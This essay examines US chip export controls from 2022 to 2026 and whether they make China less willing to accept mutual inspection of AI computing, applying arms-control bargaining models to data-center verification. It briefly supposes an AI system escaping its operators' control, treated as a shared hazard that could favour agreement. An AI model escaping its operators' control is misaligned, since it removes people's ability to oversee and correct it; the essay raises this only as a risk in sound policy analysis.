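# Chip export controls and China's consent to mutual AI verification

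## What do the chip controls restrict, and what would mutual verification involve?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted China's access to the specialized chips that companies use to build and run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). It controls exports of the chips, the equipment that makes them, and computing time that Chinese firms rent abroad. This is a policy of denial, in which one state withholds a technology from a rival. Many proposals for limiting dangerous AI development rely instead on mutual verification, in which each party to an agreement can check that the other is keeping it. The two approaches are in tension because the United States can verify little without the consent of the government whose companies it is cutting off. Most of the data centers in question are in China, and that government would have to open them. Denying chips requires no such consent,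 because the rules bind American firms and their customers abroad.

Export controls and mutual verification both focus on compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems. Most of it comes from specialized chips in data centers. Developers also need data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments have little control over these because researchers take their methods with them when they change jobs, and anyone who obtains a trained model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can copy them. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects, so a government can block their sale and an inspector can count them. A few companies make the advanced chips, and training a leading model takes tens of thousands of them, housed in buildings with heavy power lines and cooling equipment.

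The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives the official reasoning, which is that computing power above a certain level can train and run models that help with weapons design, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation. Someone drafting an arms-control agreement would start from the same link between chips and dangerous capability, but would try to limit what both sides do with their chips instead of how many one side can buy. But the link is loose. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that opposes chip sales to China, describes how Chinese firms make up for scarce hardware by splitting a task across many chips and running them for longer, which uses more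 energy. Counting a country's chips shows the most it could compute in a month, but not what it did compute.

### Chips, equipment and rented computing

The chip controls set a performance limit. BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200, the chip at the center of the dispute in 2026, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Exporters need a license to ship chips above the limit to China, and for the most capable chips BIS applies a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses by default.

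Controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many good chips China can produce for itself. A Chinese company that cannot buy an H200 may try to make a similar chip, but for that it needs machines supplied by a few American, Japanese and Dutch firms. These controls take effect more slowly than controls on the chips themselves, because factories can keep using the machines they already have.

Controls on remote access cover chips that never enter China, such as those a Chinese firm uses over the internet by renting time in a Malaysian data center. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes past BIS advice that such a service fell outside the export rules because the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the user. Verification would also differ for rented chips, because Beijing could not keep inspectors out, and the host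 government and the building's owner would decide whom to admit.

### The US rules from October 2022 to November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its first rule on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking. On 17 October 2023 it tightened the controls on chips with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) and on equipment with *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, a legal summary, describes the changes. BIS had judged chips partly by how fast they exchange data with one another. It replaced that criterion with performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area, and asked exporters to notify it about chips in a "gray zone" below the new threshold. It also extended the license requirement to 43 countries to stop Chinese buyers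 from routing chips through them. For equipment, it added machines that make certain chips below the 16-nanometer generation, apparently to match Japanese and Dutch restrictions. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI processor.

Just before it left office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule would have required a license to ship advanced chips anywhere in the world except to 18 allies and partners, and capped shipments to many other countries. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*,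 it instead issued a much narrower warning that supplying chips to a data center that trains models for Chinese firms was a "red flag" for possible military use.

Meanwhile, US policy on direct chip sales to China changed repeatedly. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay under the American limit. The administration banned its sale to China anyway in April 2025, then promised licenses for it and AMD's MI308 three months later. Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* connects this reversal with that year's tariff dispute. On 8 December 2025, President Trump went further by allowing American firms to sell China the H200 if the US government received 25 percent of the revenue. FDD rates the H200 at nearly six times the power of the H20.

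The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into effect on 15 January 2026. For chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second, BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, on several conditions:

- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and may not delay any American order.
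- The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must list remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal must test each shipment, at least by sampling, on American soil before it leaves.

A presidential proclamation issued at about the same time put a 25 percent tariff on advanced chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). Because a chip made in Taiwan must come to the United States for its test, the importer owes the tariff. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China by 24 February, according to an enforcement official's testimony to Congress, reported in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export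 Enforcer Says* (2026). *Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), attributes the stall to both governments, since Chinese customs officials had barred the chip in January.

Chinese companies could still rent computing power abroad. The October 2023 rule prohibited exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this covered computing sold as a service. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became top-ten importers of AI chips as companies built data centers there to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS closed most of this route with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still taking comments. The rule was filed on 16 November 2026 and took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS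 Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows the center will give companies from China, or from other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million TPP in total. Sites that share work over a network count as one data center. The National Law Review's figures for common chips show how those chips compare with this threshold and the January limit.

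| Chip | TPP | License policy for direct sale to China since January 2026 | Number of chips that exceeds the rental threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | Case by case | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | Case by case | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | Presumption of denial | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | Presumption of denial | 223 |

The license requirement still applies after the chips are sold. An owner who later starts renting to Chinese firms above the threshold needs a license, and owners who were already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one. If a data center operator will not name its customers, BIS presumes that the seller knows who they are. The rule has gaps, some of them deliberate. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies run. As written, the rule also does not cover chips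 that a Chinese firm rents inside the United States.

The same rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely points of diversion. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists a requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in the first five countries if the supplier reports each month who received which chips, how many, and where. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the full list of what the supplier must report. These reports will give the US government something close to a running inventory of the chips at these American-owned sites, but it has nothing comparable for data centers in China.

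The legal basis for the rental controls is open to question. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains that large-scale renting to Chinese firms had been unlawful since 2023, but Morrison Foerster calls this claim contestable. WilmerHale adds that BIS had earlier asked Congress for new powers over remote access, which suggests that BIS doubted it already had them. The BIS announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule, and WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split inside the government.

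On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, on its Entity List, together with six firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. American suppliers need a license to sell to companies on that list, and Commerce will apply a presumption of denial to applications. The authorities had been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted AI chips to China, and the company says it complies with US law, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Part of the two-year delay may have been political, and Democratic lawmakers have opened a probe into Nvidia's influence on the investigation.

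### What verification would require

Some export-control requirements resemble verification. Laboratories test chips, buyers screen their customers, and exporters file lists of users. But the American government imposes these checks on people who want American goods, and Chinese officials cannot inspect anything in the United States in return. Reciprocal monitoring means that both sides accept continuing observation on the same terms.

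Suppose the two governments agreed not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁶ operations, a figure chosen only for illustration. The length of a training run is the total number of operations divided by the combined useful speed of the chips. An H200 working on 16-bit numbers might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated speed. Ten thousand of them would reach the limit in about 290 days, and 100,000 in about 29. The 758 chips of the November threshold would need more than ten years. Each government would therefore have to know roughly how many chips the other has in one place and what they are being used for, since a large cluster could be used all year to answer customers' questions without breaking the agreement.

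Verification would begin with each government declaring its advanced chips by type, number and location, along with every data center above an agreed size. Inspectors from the other side, or from an international body, would then visit the declared sites and check serial numbers against the list, probably for a random sample of chips. They would also need some right to visit undeclared sites, because a state that wanted to cheat would leave its secret cluster off the list.

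Checking how chips are used is harder, because a hall of chips training a forbidden model looks the same to a visitor as an identical hall serving a shopping site. Inspectors would need records of the jobs the chips had run and a way to test them, such as measuring power draw and network traffic or re-running a sample of the work on hardware that both sides trust. Checking use also exposes the most to a rival, since the records could reveal how a company designs its models and who its customers are.

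All of these steps need the consent of the inspected state. In a mutual arrangement, that includes the United States, whose companies would have to admit inspectors acting for China. Without consent, a government has to rely on intelligence from satellite images, trade records, intercepted communications and informants. Intelligence is good at finding big new sites. A hundred thousand H200s, rated at up to 700 watts each, can draw 70 megawatts excluding cooling, and the substation they need is visible in satellite images. But the 758 chips of the November threshold draw about half a megawatt and fit in 95 servers, which could stand on one floor of an ordinary building. Export files help with counting chips, but they leave out smuggled chips and those that Huawei and other Chinese makers produce at home. Intelligence reveals little about how chips are used, beyond what an informant or an intercept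 supplies. In an agreement, it would be most useful for identifying undeclared buildings for inspectors to ask about.

The November rule may make verification harder, because Chinese firms that lose their rented computing capacity in Southeast Asia will try to replace some of it in China, where only Beijing can grant inspectors access.

Setting up a hotline or promising to notify the other side of accidents is a much smaller commitment for a government than accepting verification. If Beijing reported that an AI system had escaped its operators' control, Washington would have only Beijing's account and could not check it. Such a channel might still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. But officials can set one up without letting anyone into a data center, so a government's agreement to one is weak evidence that it would accept inspection.

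## Why would a government let a rival inspect its computing?

A government that admits a rival's inspectors reveals information that the rival could use against it. It will agree only if it expects something worth more in return, such as assurance that the rival is also showing restraint, or goods the rival has been withholding. Political scientists developed the theory of such bargains for missiles and warships, and most of it applies to data centers. Chip controls complicate such a bargain because the United States would be asking to inspect a country it was already punishing.

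### Arms control between enemies

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin open *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) by defining arms control by "the recognition of the common interest" that even potential enemies have in military matters (quoted in Jervis, *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*). In the 1950s, most Americans who worked on disarmament had thought that it had to wait for better relations with the Soviet Union, or hoped that it would bring them about. Schelling and Halperin's main example was the advantage of striking first. If each side can destroy the other's missiles on the ground, each has a reason to fire early in a crisis, even if both would rather have peace. Both are safer when the missiles are harder to destroy, so a general could have purely military reasons to want an agreement that makes them harder to destroy. According to *The Future of Arms Control*, it is not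 clear that this kind of cooperation reduces the level of armament.

On this view, two governments can limit AI development without trusting or liking each other. They need something that both want to avoid, such as an expense or an AI system that escapes its operators' control. They may still want different things from the agreement. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), writes that states negotiate for disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several of these at once. An American negotiator might want limits on training runs both to prevent accidents and to preserve the American lead in chips. Chinese officials would suspect the second motive and find the limits less appealing because of it.

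### Promises that neither side can enforce

Rivals often fail to reach agreements that would benefit both sides. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, examined this puzzle in the case of war. Because fighting harms both sides, there should be some settlement that leaves each at least as well off as it expects to be from fighting. He found two main reasons why rational governments might miss it. The first is that leaders have private information about their own strength and resolve, and can get better terms by misrepresenting it. The second is a commitment problem, in which at least one side would later have a reason to break the agreement and nobody could enforce it.

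In Fearon's example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep each other honest by threatening to retaliate, but that fails here because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate.

Shifts in power cause the same trouble more often. A state that expects to grow stronger would gladly promise not to exploit its future strength, if that would stop a rival from attacking now. But once it is strong it will demand more, and the rival knows this. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by settling. In his simplest case, where both governments care about the future nearly as much as the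 present, the declining state fights if

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here d is the fraction of the disputed prize that war would destroy, and Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the declining state fights when it expects the rival's chance to jump by more than 25 percentage points (0.2 ÷ 0.8). If the same change happens gradually, the two states can keep adjusting their settlement.

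A concession can itself shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns feared he would use the islands to press for more, and so the two countries fought a war that both governments had wanted to avoid.

Both halves of a chips-for-inspection bargain have this property. Loosening the controls would give China chips that it could keep using after expelling the inspectors. Inspection would give the United States knowledge of Chinese data centers that it would keep after restoring the controls. Whoever delivers first has to rely on the other's promise. Fearon's analysis suggests that making concessions in small steps would partly solve this problem, which is serious only when even the smallest possible concession changes the balance sharply. A government can license chips a few thousand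 at a time, but it can't disclose the location of a secret site in stages.

### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse inspection because of a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the inspector where the inspected state is weak. They think the usual explanation for arms races, that each side fears secret cheating, is incomplete because a state could prove that it was complying by letting the other side look.

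Their model has two states, A, which monitors, and B, which may arm. The two divide a disputed stake in each of an endless series of periods, and a period runs as follows:

1. A either takes a costly action against B, which ends the game, or offers a division of the stake.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts the offer or rejects it. Rejection ends the game in conflict.
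3. If B accepts, it chooses whether to invest in arms at a cost of k. The investment succeeds with probability λ, and A learns of a success at once.
4. If B invested and failed, A detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. A never gets a false alarm.

The costly action can be an invasion, an arms build-up or sanctions that constrain B's military, so American chip controls would count as one.

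Without a deal, B stays closed and arms, because a better-armed state can demand a larger share. A may respond with war or an arms race. A deal saves what both would have wasted, and A can use the savings to reward B for not arming. B will comply if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the total saving, G is what B would gain by becoming newly armed, and δ is the weight the states give to the next period relative to this one. The expression in brackets is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because it succeeds or because A detects it. The left side is therefore the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

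In an invented example, the whole stake is worth 100 over time and δ is 0.99. A conflict would leave A with 60 and B with 30 and waste the other 10. Once newly armed, B could get 90, a gain of 60. Investing uses up 1 and succeeds one time in ten. B then complies as long as A would detect a failed attempt at least 44 percent of the time. If B could arm faster, with a success rate of 15 percent, that minimum would be 76 percent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. If satellites and spies alone can meet it, the states can make a deal without inspections, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal.

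When intelligence is not enough to verify the deal, B has to allow inspection, and the deal must then also meet a security requirement. Inspection must not reveal so much about B's weaknesses that A would do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the deal. In the example, no division of the stake satisfies both sides if inspection raises the value of conflict to A from 60 to more than 65.

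Both requirements can be met only if B loses little enough security for each gain in detection. Suppose A can detect 20 percent of attempts without help, and each additional 10 percentage points of detection shifts one point of the value of conflict from B to A. Any detection rate between about 47 and 70 percent then supports a deal. (The minimum is higher than 44 percent because an exposed B has more to gain from arming.) If shifting one point added only 4 percentage points of detection, A would need a rate of about 54 percent, but anything above 40 percent would be unsafe for B, so they could not agree on any level of inspection.

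Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if inspection revealed only whether B was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. A would respond at least as quickly as it would without a deal, and both sides would save the cost of arming. In an online appendix, they show that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

The model fits the chip dispute imperfectly, because A's costly action ends the game. The United States took its costly action in 2022 but can still negotiate, lift the controls or tighten them. A state that is already being punished when its rival asks to inspect its computing requires a separate calculation.

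### Iraq, the interwar navies and the missile treaty

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three groups of cases. In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors wanted access to Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programs. Saddam lived in the palaces and the same office protected him, while the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger to the regime of giving in to the inspectors' latest request.

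Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials still took its obstruction of inspectors as evidence that it was hiding weapons. They could make the same mistake about a Chinese data center. If Beijing kept inspectors out, it might be hiding a forbidden training run, but it might also be hiding smuggled chips or protecting a company's trade secrets.

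Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not aircraft or armies. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track of them and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory that made commercial planes could soon make bombers. France insisted on inspections for any limits on land and air forces. Britain refused them, largely because its stocks of war material had run low. Ministers feared that inspectors would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard" and that France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. A government short of advanced chips could have the same motive for refusing inspections.

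During the Cold War, talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites made it possible to count missiles from above. Intermediate-range missiles were harder to count this way because they were small and mobile. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any place and any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided they could not accept such visits to their own plants either. The second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, produced the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Negotiators settled on intrusive inspection of a single production facility, using a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

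Jervis, by contrast, attributes the breakthroughs of those years more to changes inside the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev than to technical ingenuity. His account overlaps with that of Coe and Vaynman, who also report that Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspection after concluding that the military was mainly covering up its own incompetence. But if political change was the main cause, a clever sensor would not have persuaded an earlier Soviet government to accept inspection.

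The evidence for the trade-off is strongest in Iraq, where the recordings show what the leaders themselves were worried about. Coe and Vaynman also note that the arms races in their three groups of cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure shows how important the cases are, but not how much of the spending inspection could have prevented.

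A very large data center is as hard to hide as a battleship, but the use of its chips is as hard to judge from outside as the output of an aircraft factory. Job records would show how the chips were used, but they also contain the secrets that inspection puts at risk. The general problem is still unsolved for older weapons too. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) describes it as proving compliance without becoming more vulnerable to espionage.

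### A condition for accepting inspection

The choice facing a state under export controls can be reduced to one line. This is an illustration and not an established model. The denied state accepts inspection when

c + q·r ≥ t

On the left, c is the cost and risk of racing that an agreement would spare the state, r is the value of the relief on offer, and q is the chance that the other side keeps its promise of relief. On the right, t is the disclosure cost, the harm the state expects if inspectors show its rival things the rival can exploit. All except q are in the same arbitrary units.

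| Situation | c | r | t | Does the denied state accept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 15 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Controls that stay in place | 15 | 0 | 20 | No |
| Controls, with relief on offer | 15 | 15 | 20 | Yes, if q is at least 1/3 |
| Controls that no longer bite | 15 | 0 | 20 | No |

Without export controls, the state gains 15 from mutual verification and loses 10 from disclosure, so it lets the inspectors in. Controls raise the loss from disclosure to 20, and the state refuses. If it is offered relief worth 15 and expects to receive it with probability q, it accepts when 15 + 15q ≥ 20, so q must be at least one-third. Smaller offers have to be more believable. Relief worth 10 requires a probability of at least one-half, relief worth 5 requires certainty, and relief worth less than 5 is never enough.

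In the last row, the chokepoint has lapsed. A chokepoint is a stage of the supply chain held by so few suppliers that they can cut others off, and this one stops giving leverage once China can make or smuggle what it needs. Relief from the controls is then worth nothing to China, which still has as much to lose from disclosure. The state that imposed the controls is in a weaker position to get inspection than if it had never imposed them, and it can no longer offer relief in exchange.

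That result depends heavily on the assumption that controls raise t. They could do so because a rival that can cut off supplies can do more damage with what it learns. Washington could use a list of serial numbers from a Chinese data center to identify smuggled chips and the dealers who sold them. The list would also show how far Chinese chips had replaced American ones, which would help Washington decide what to restrict next. But Beijing would want to protect model designs and military customers whether or not the controls existed. In the example, controls change the answer only if they push t above 15, so the state would still accept if they raised it from 10 to 14.

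Also, t probably would not stay high after the controls had lost their force. A country that makes all the chips it needs has no smugglers to protect, and a rival cannot hurt it by cutting off supplies. If t fell back to 10, the state would accept inspection without any relief. But a new domestic chip industry would have its own secrets, and officials who had spent years hiding their supply lines might keep hiding them.

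The example also holds c at 15 throughout, although controls could move it either way. A state short of chips spends more to keep up, which makes a truce attractive, but a truce could also lock it into second place. The value that the denied state puts on relief, r, may be far below the market price of the chips. When Washington moved to allow H200 sales in January 2026, Chinese customs officials barred the chip. And q may fall as r rises, since a larger concession gives opponents in Washington more to attack.

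Finally, t depends on the kind of inspection. It should measure what the state would lose through disclosure under the least intrusive arrangement that would satisfy the other side. Better technology can reduce that loss, as the missile sensor did. In the example, an inspection method that cut t from 20 to 15 would be enough by itself. It would have the same effect as a one-in-three chance of relief worth 15, without requiring anyone to believe a promise.

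### What the denying state gives up

The United States has its own calculation to make. It would hand over part of its lead in chips and open its own data centers to inspection. With capital letters for the denying state, it accepts when

Q·C ≥ L + T

C is the cost and risk of racing that the government avoids if the agreement works. Q is the chance that it works, either because the other side complies or because inspectors catch its cheating in time. L is the value of the lead that the government gives up through relief, and T is what it loses through its own disclosures.

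Both conditions have to hold for the same package. Let x be the share of the controls that the United States lifts, from 0 to 1. Full relief is worth 15 to China, as before, and costs the United States 20. With C at 25, Q at 0.8 and T at 5, the United States accepts if 20 ≥ 20x + 5, so it will lift at most three quarters of the controls. If China puts the chance of receiving the relief at one half, it accepts when 15 + 7.5x ≥ 20, so it needs at least two thirds of them lifted. A deal is therefore possible only in the narrow range between two thirds and three quarters. If China puts the chance at 40 percent instead, it needs 83 percent of the controls lifted, which is more than the United States will give.

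Stricter inspection can also prevent a deal. Suppose that more intrusive visits raise Q to 0.9 and China's disclosure cost to 22. The United States would be more confident and lift up to 88 percent of the controls, but China would want 93 percent. This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off again, except that relief can make up for some of the lost security.

With no relief, the American condition holds easily, at 20 against 5. American officials who considered only this condition would conclude that they should demand inspection and keep every control, and in the example China would refuse. L also shrinks along with r as Chinese firms find substitutes. The United States then loses less by lifting the controls, so Washington may become most willing to offer relief when the offer has little value left to China.

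### If one side expects to win outright

So far C and c have represented the race as a burden that both sides would like to avoid. Some people expect that the first country to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people, would gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. A government that believes this would also see an agreement as giving up its chance at that advantage.

Suppose victory is worth 100 and defeat −100. With even odds these cancel out, and the earlier conditions are unchanged. If the United States believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning, racing gains it 20 on average (60 − 40). C falls from 25 to 5, and Q·C is then 4, less than the 5 the United States loses through disclosure, so it would refuse even if it didn't have to relax any export controls. If China agrees that its own chance is only 40 percent, c rises from 15 to 35 and China would accept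 inspection with every control still in place, so it is the leader that blocks the deal.

If both sides believe they have a 60 percent chance of winning, both refuse inspection. Fearon finds this kind of disagreement before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan could not correct the Russian estimate, because explaining its plan would have helped Russia defeat it. AI developers would face a similar difficulty, since the most convincing proof of a lead might be the method that produced it.

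A shared fear of losing control of AI has the opposite effect and makes inspection more acceptable. If the race also has a one-in-five chance of ending with a system nobody can control, and each side would then lose 100, racing loses the United States 4 on average, even with its 60 percent chance of beating China, and C rises to 29. This assumes that the original figures did not already include the danger. The United States would again accept inspection and would lift most of the export controls to get it. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether each government sees advanced AI mainly as a prize or as a hazard.

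The possibility of a decisive win also weakens enforcement, because restoring the controls would not punish a state that had already won. Coe and Vaynman's result still leaves room for a deal if monitoring is fast enough and reveals little else. A large cluster could finish a forbidden training run in about a month, so an inspector who came every three months could arrive after it was over. Continuous monitoring would catch the run, but everyone would have to disclose more.

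Without a deal, the side that expects to lose has a motive to act early. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. Powell's condition supports this argument if AI would bring a large enough jump in power. But the losing side would have to foresee the jump and be confident of its size, and Fearon himself doubts that the advantage of striking first is often enough to start a war. He notes that even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about that advantage, they did not reason that one side would attack whatever settlement they reached. If AI capabilities improve in smaller steps that each side can see and respond to, states have more time to bargain and less reason to attack.

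## Have the controls made China less willing to accept inspection?

The United States has not publicly asked China to open its data centers to inspection, so there is no Chinese response to study. The evidence is indirect. It comes from what Chinese officials and scholars say about the controls, Beijing's behavior in 2026 as Washington loosened some controls and tightened others, and nuclear talks unrelated to chips.

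The controls could have given Beijing four reasons to resist inspection. An agreement signed while the controls are in force might lock China into second place. A truthful list of China's chips would include smuggled ones. Inspectors might learn things that would help Washington target its next controls. And the controls may have convinced Chinese officials that Washington writes rules about AI to hold China back.

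### Would an agreement keep China in second place?

Some Chinese commentators think the United States wants to manage AI's risks jointly with China while keeping its technological advantage. After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, Cui Fan, who teaches at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, said that Washington seemed to want this, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

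Poe Zhao, a Chinese technology analyst, told The Indian Express something similar. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called for developers to slow the most advanced work and proposed blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal as well as its safety benefits. When Reuters asked China's Foreign Ministry about the essay, a spokesman said that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI. Zhao reads this as a response to how the essay framed the issue, and notes that the spokesman took no position on any particular way of slowing down.

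Statements by American officials support Cui's reading. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks with China for the United States. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the day after the Shenzhen meeting, he said American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

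Whether an agreement would keep China second depends on what it limits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American developer can use 500,000 advanced chips in one training run and a Chinese developer can use 100,000. If both countries froze their largest runs at the present size, the five-to-one ratio would last as long as the agreement. If they instead capped runs at 100,000 chips, the American developer would give up its whole advantage in training, though it could still use its other chips to serve more customers, and the Chinese developer would give up nothing it has today. The controls make a freeze less attractive to China but a common cap more attractive, because they are part of the reason the Americans have more to give up. The objection that an agreement would keep China second therefore applies to some agreements, not to inspection in general.

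A government that expects to catch up in AI in a few years has a reason to refuse a freeze now, even without chip export controls. *Ball game's over* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that Chinese authorities regard the American lead in AI models as temporary. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China is close enough to believe it can catch up and that this complicates cooperation, according to VOA.

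### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese officials are unlikely to say publicly that a declaration would expose smuggled chips, because that would admit the smuggling, so the case for this mechanism rests on how a declaration would work. A list of serial numbers would let American investigators look up each chip in the maker's sales records and find the customer who let it be diverted. They wouldn't need the records for the B200. BIS refuses licenses for it by default, so a data center full of B200s in China would almost certainly contain smuggled chips. They would need the records for older Nvidia chips, because Chinese firms own some of these lawfully, including hundreds of thousands of H20s that Brookings counts as sold before the ban of April 2025.

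The owners might also be in trouble with the Chinese government, since any company that smuggled in H200s after Chinese customs barred them ignored Beijing as well as Washington. Beijing would depend on such companies for an accurate declaration, and they would have good reason to leave chips out.

A limit on training would also have to cover chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, since a developer could otherwise train a forbidden model in Malaysia. Until November 2026 a Chinese company could have declared its rented capacity at little risk, because BIS had once advised that such services fell outside the rules. Under the November rule, the supplier of a large site needs a license, and a Chinese declaration could become evidence against the data center or whoever sold it the chips. The rule has probably made it riskier for Chinese firms to declare rented chips honestly. The difference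 may be small for American-owned sites in Southeast Asia, since suppliers' monthly reports will give Washington much of the same information.

How much this would matter to Beijing depends partly on how many chips are involved. Brookings thinks that the reported evasion is marginal and that Chinese firms can manage without it. The American government evidently disagrees, since it has written a new rule to stop the renting and blacklisted the cloud company Megaspeed. Even a small number of chips could make inspection awkward if institutions linked to China's military own them, because any government would be reluctant to show a rival where such chips are. Brookings mentions reports that these institutions still try to buy Nvidia chips.

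Negotiators could reduce the problem by granting an amnesty for any chip that China declared by a certain date, or by letting an international body hold the serial numbers and tell Washington only whether the totals matched. Both would require China to trust a promise that a later administration or Congress might not keep. Time may help more, because smuggled chips will make up a shrinking part of any declaration if Chinese suppliers keep gaining market share. *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects those suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of the domestic market for AI servers in 2026.

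### What Washington might do with the findings

Chinese officials have a recent reason to fear that Washington will restrict whatever it sees Chinese firms using well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released models that came close to the best American ones. According to Brookings, DeepSeek had optimized them for the H20 chip, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy it. In April the Commerce Department banned the chip. Brookings treats the ban as a response to DeepSeek's success.

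Washington didn't need inspectors to make that decision, though. DeepSeek's success was public, and Nvidia knew how many H20s it had sold. Nor did Washington need them for the November rule, which followed years of reporting about Chinese firms renting chips abroad. If the United States can aim controls this well without inspectors, inspection would add less to the danger than it first seems.

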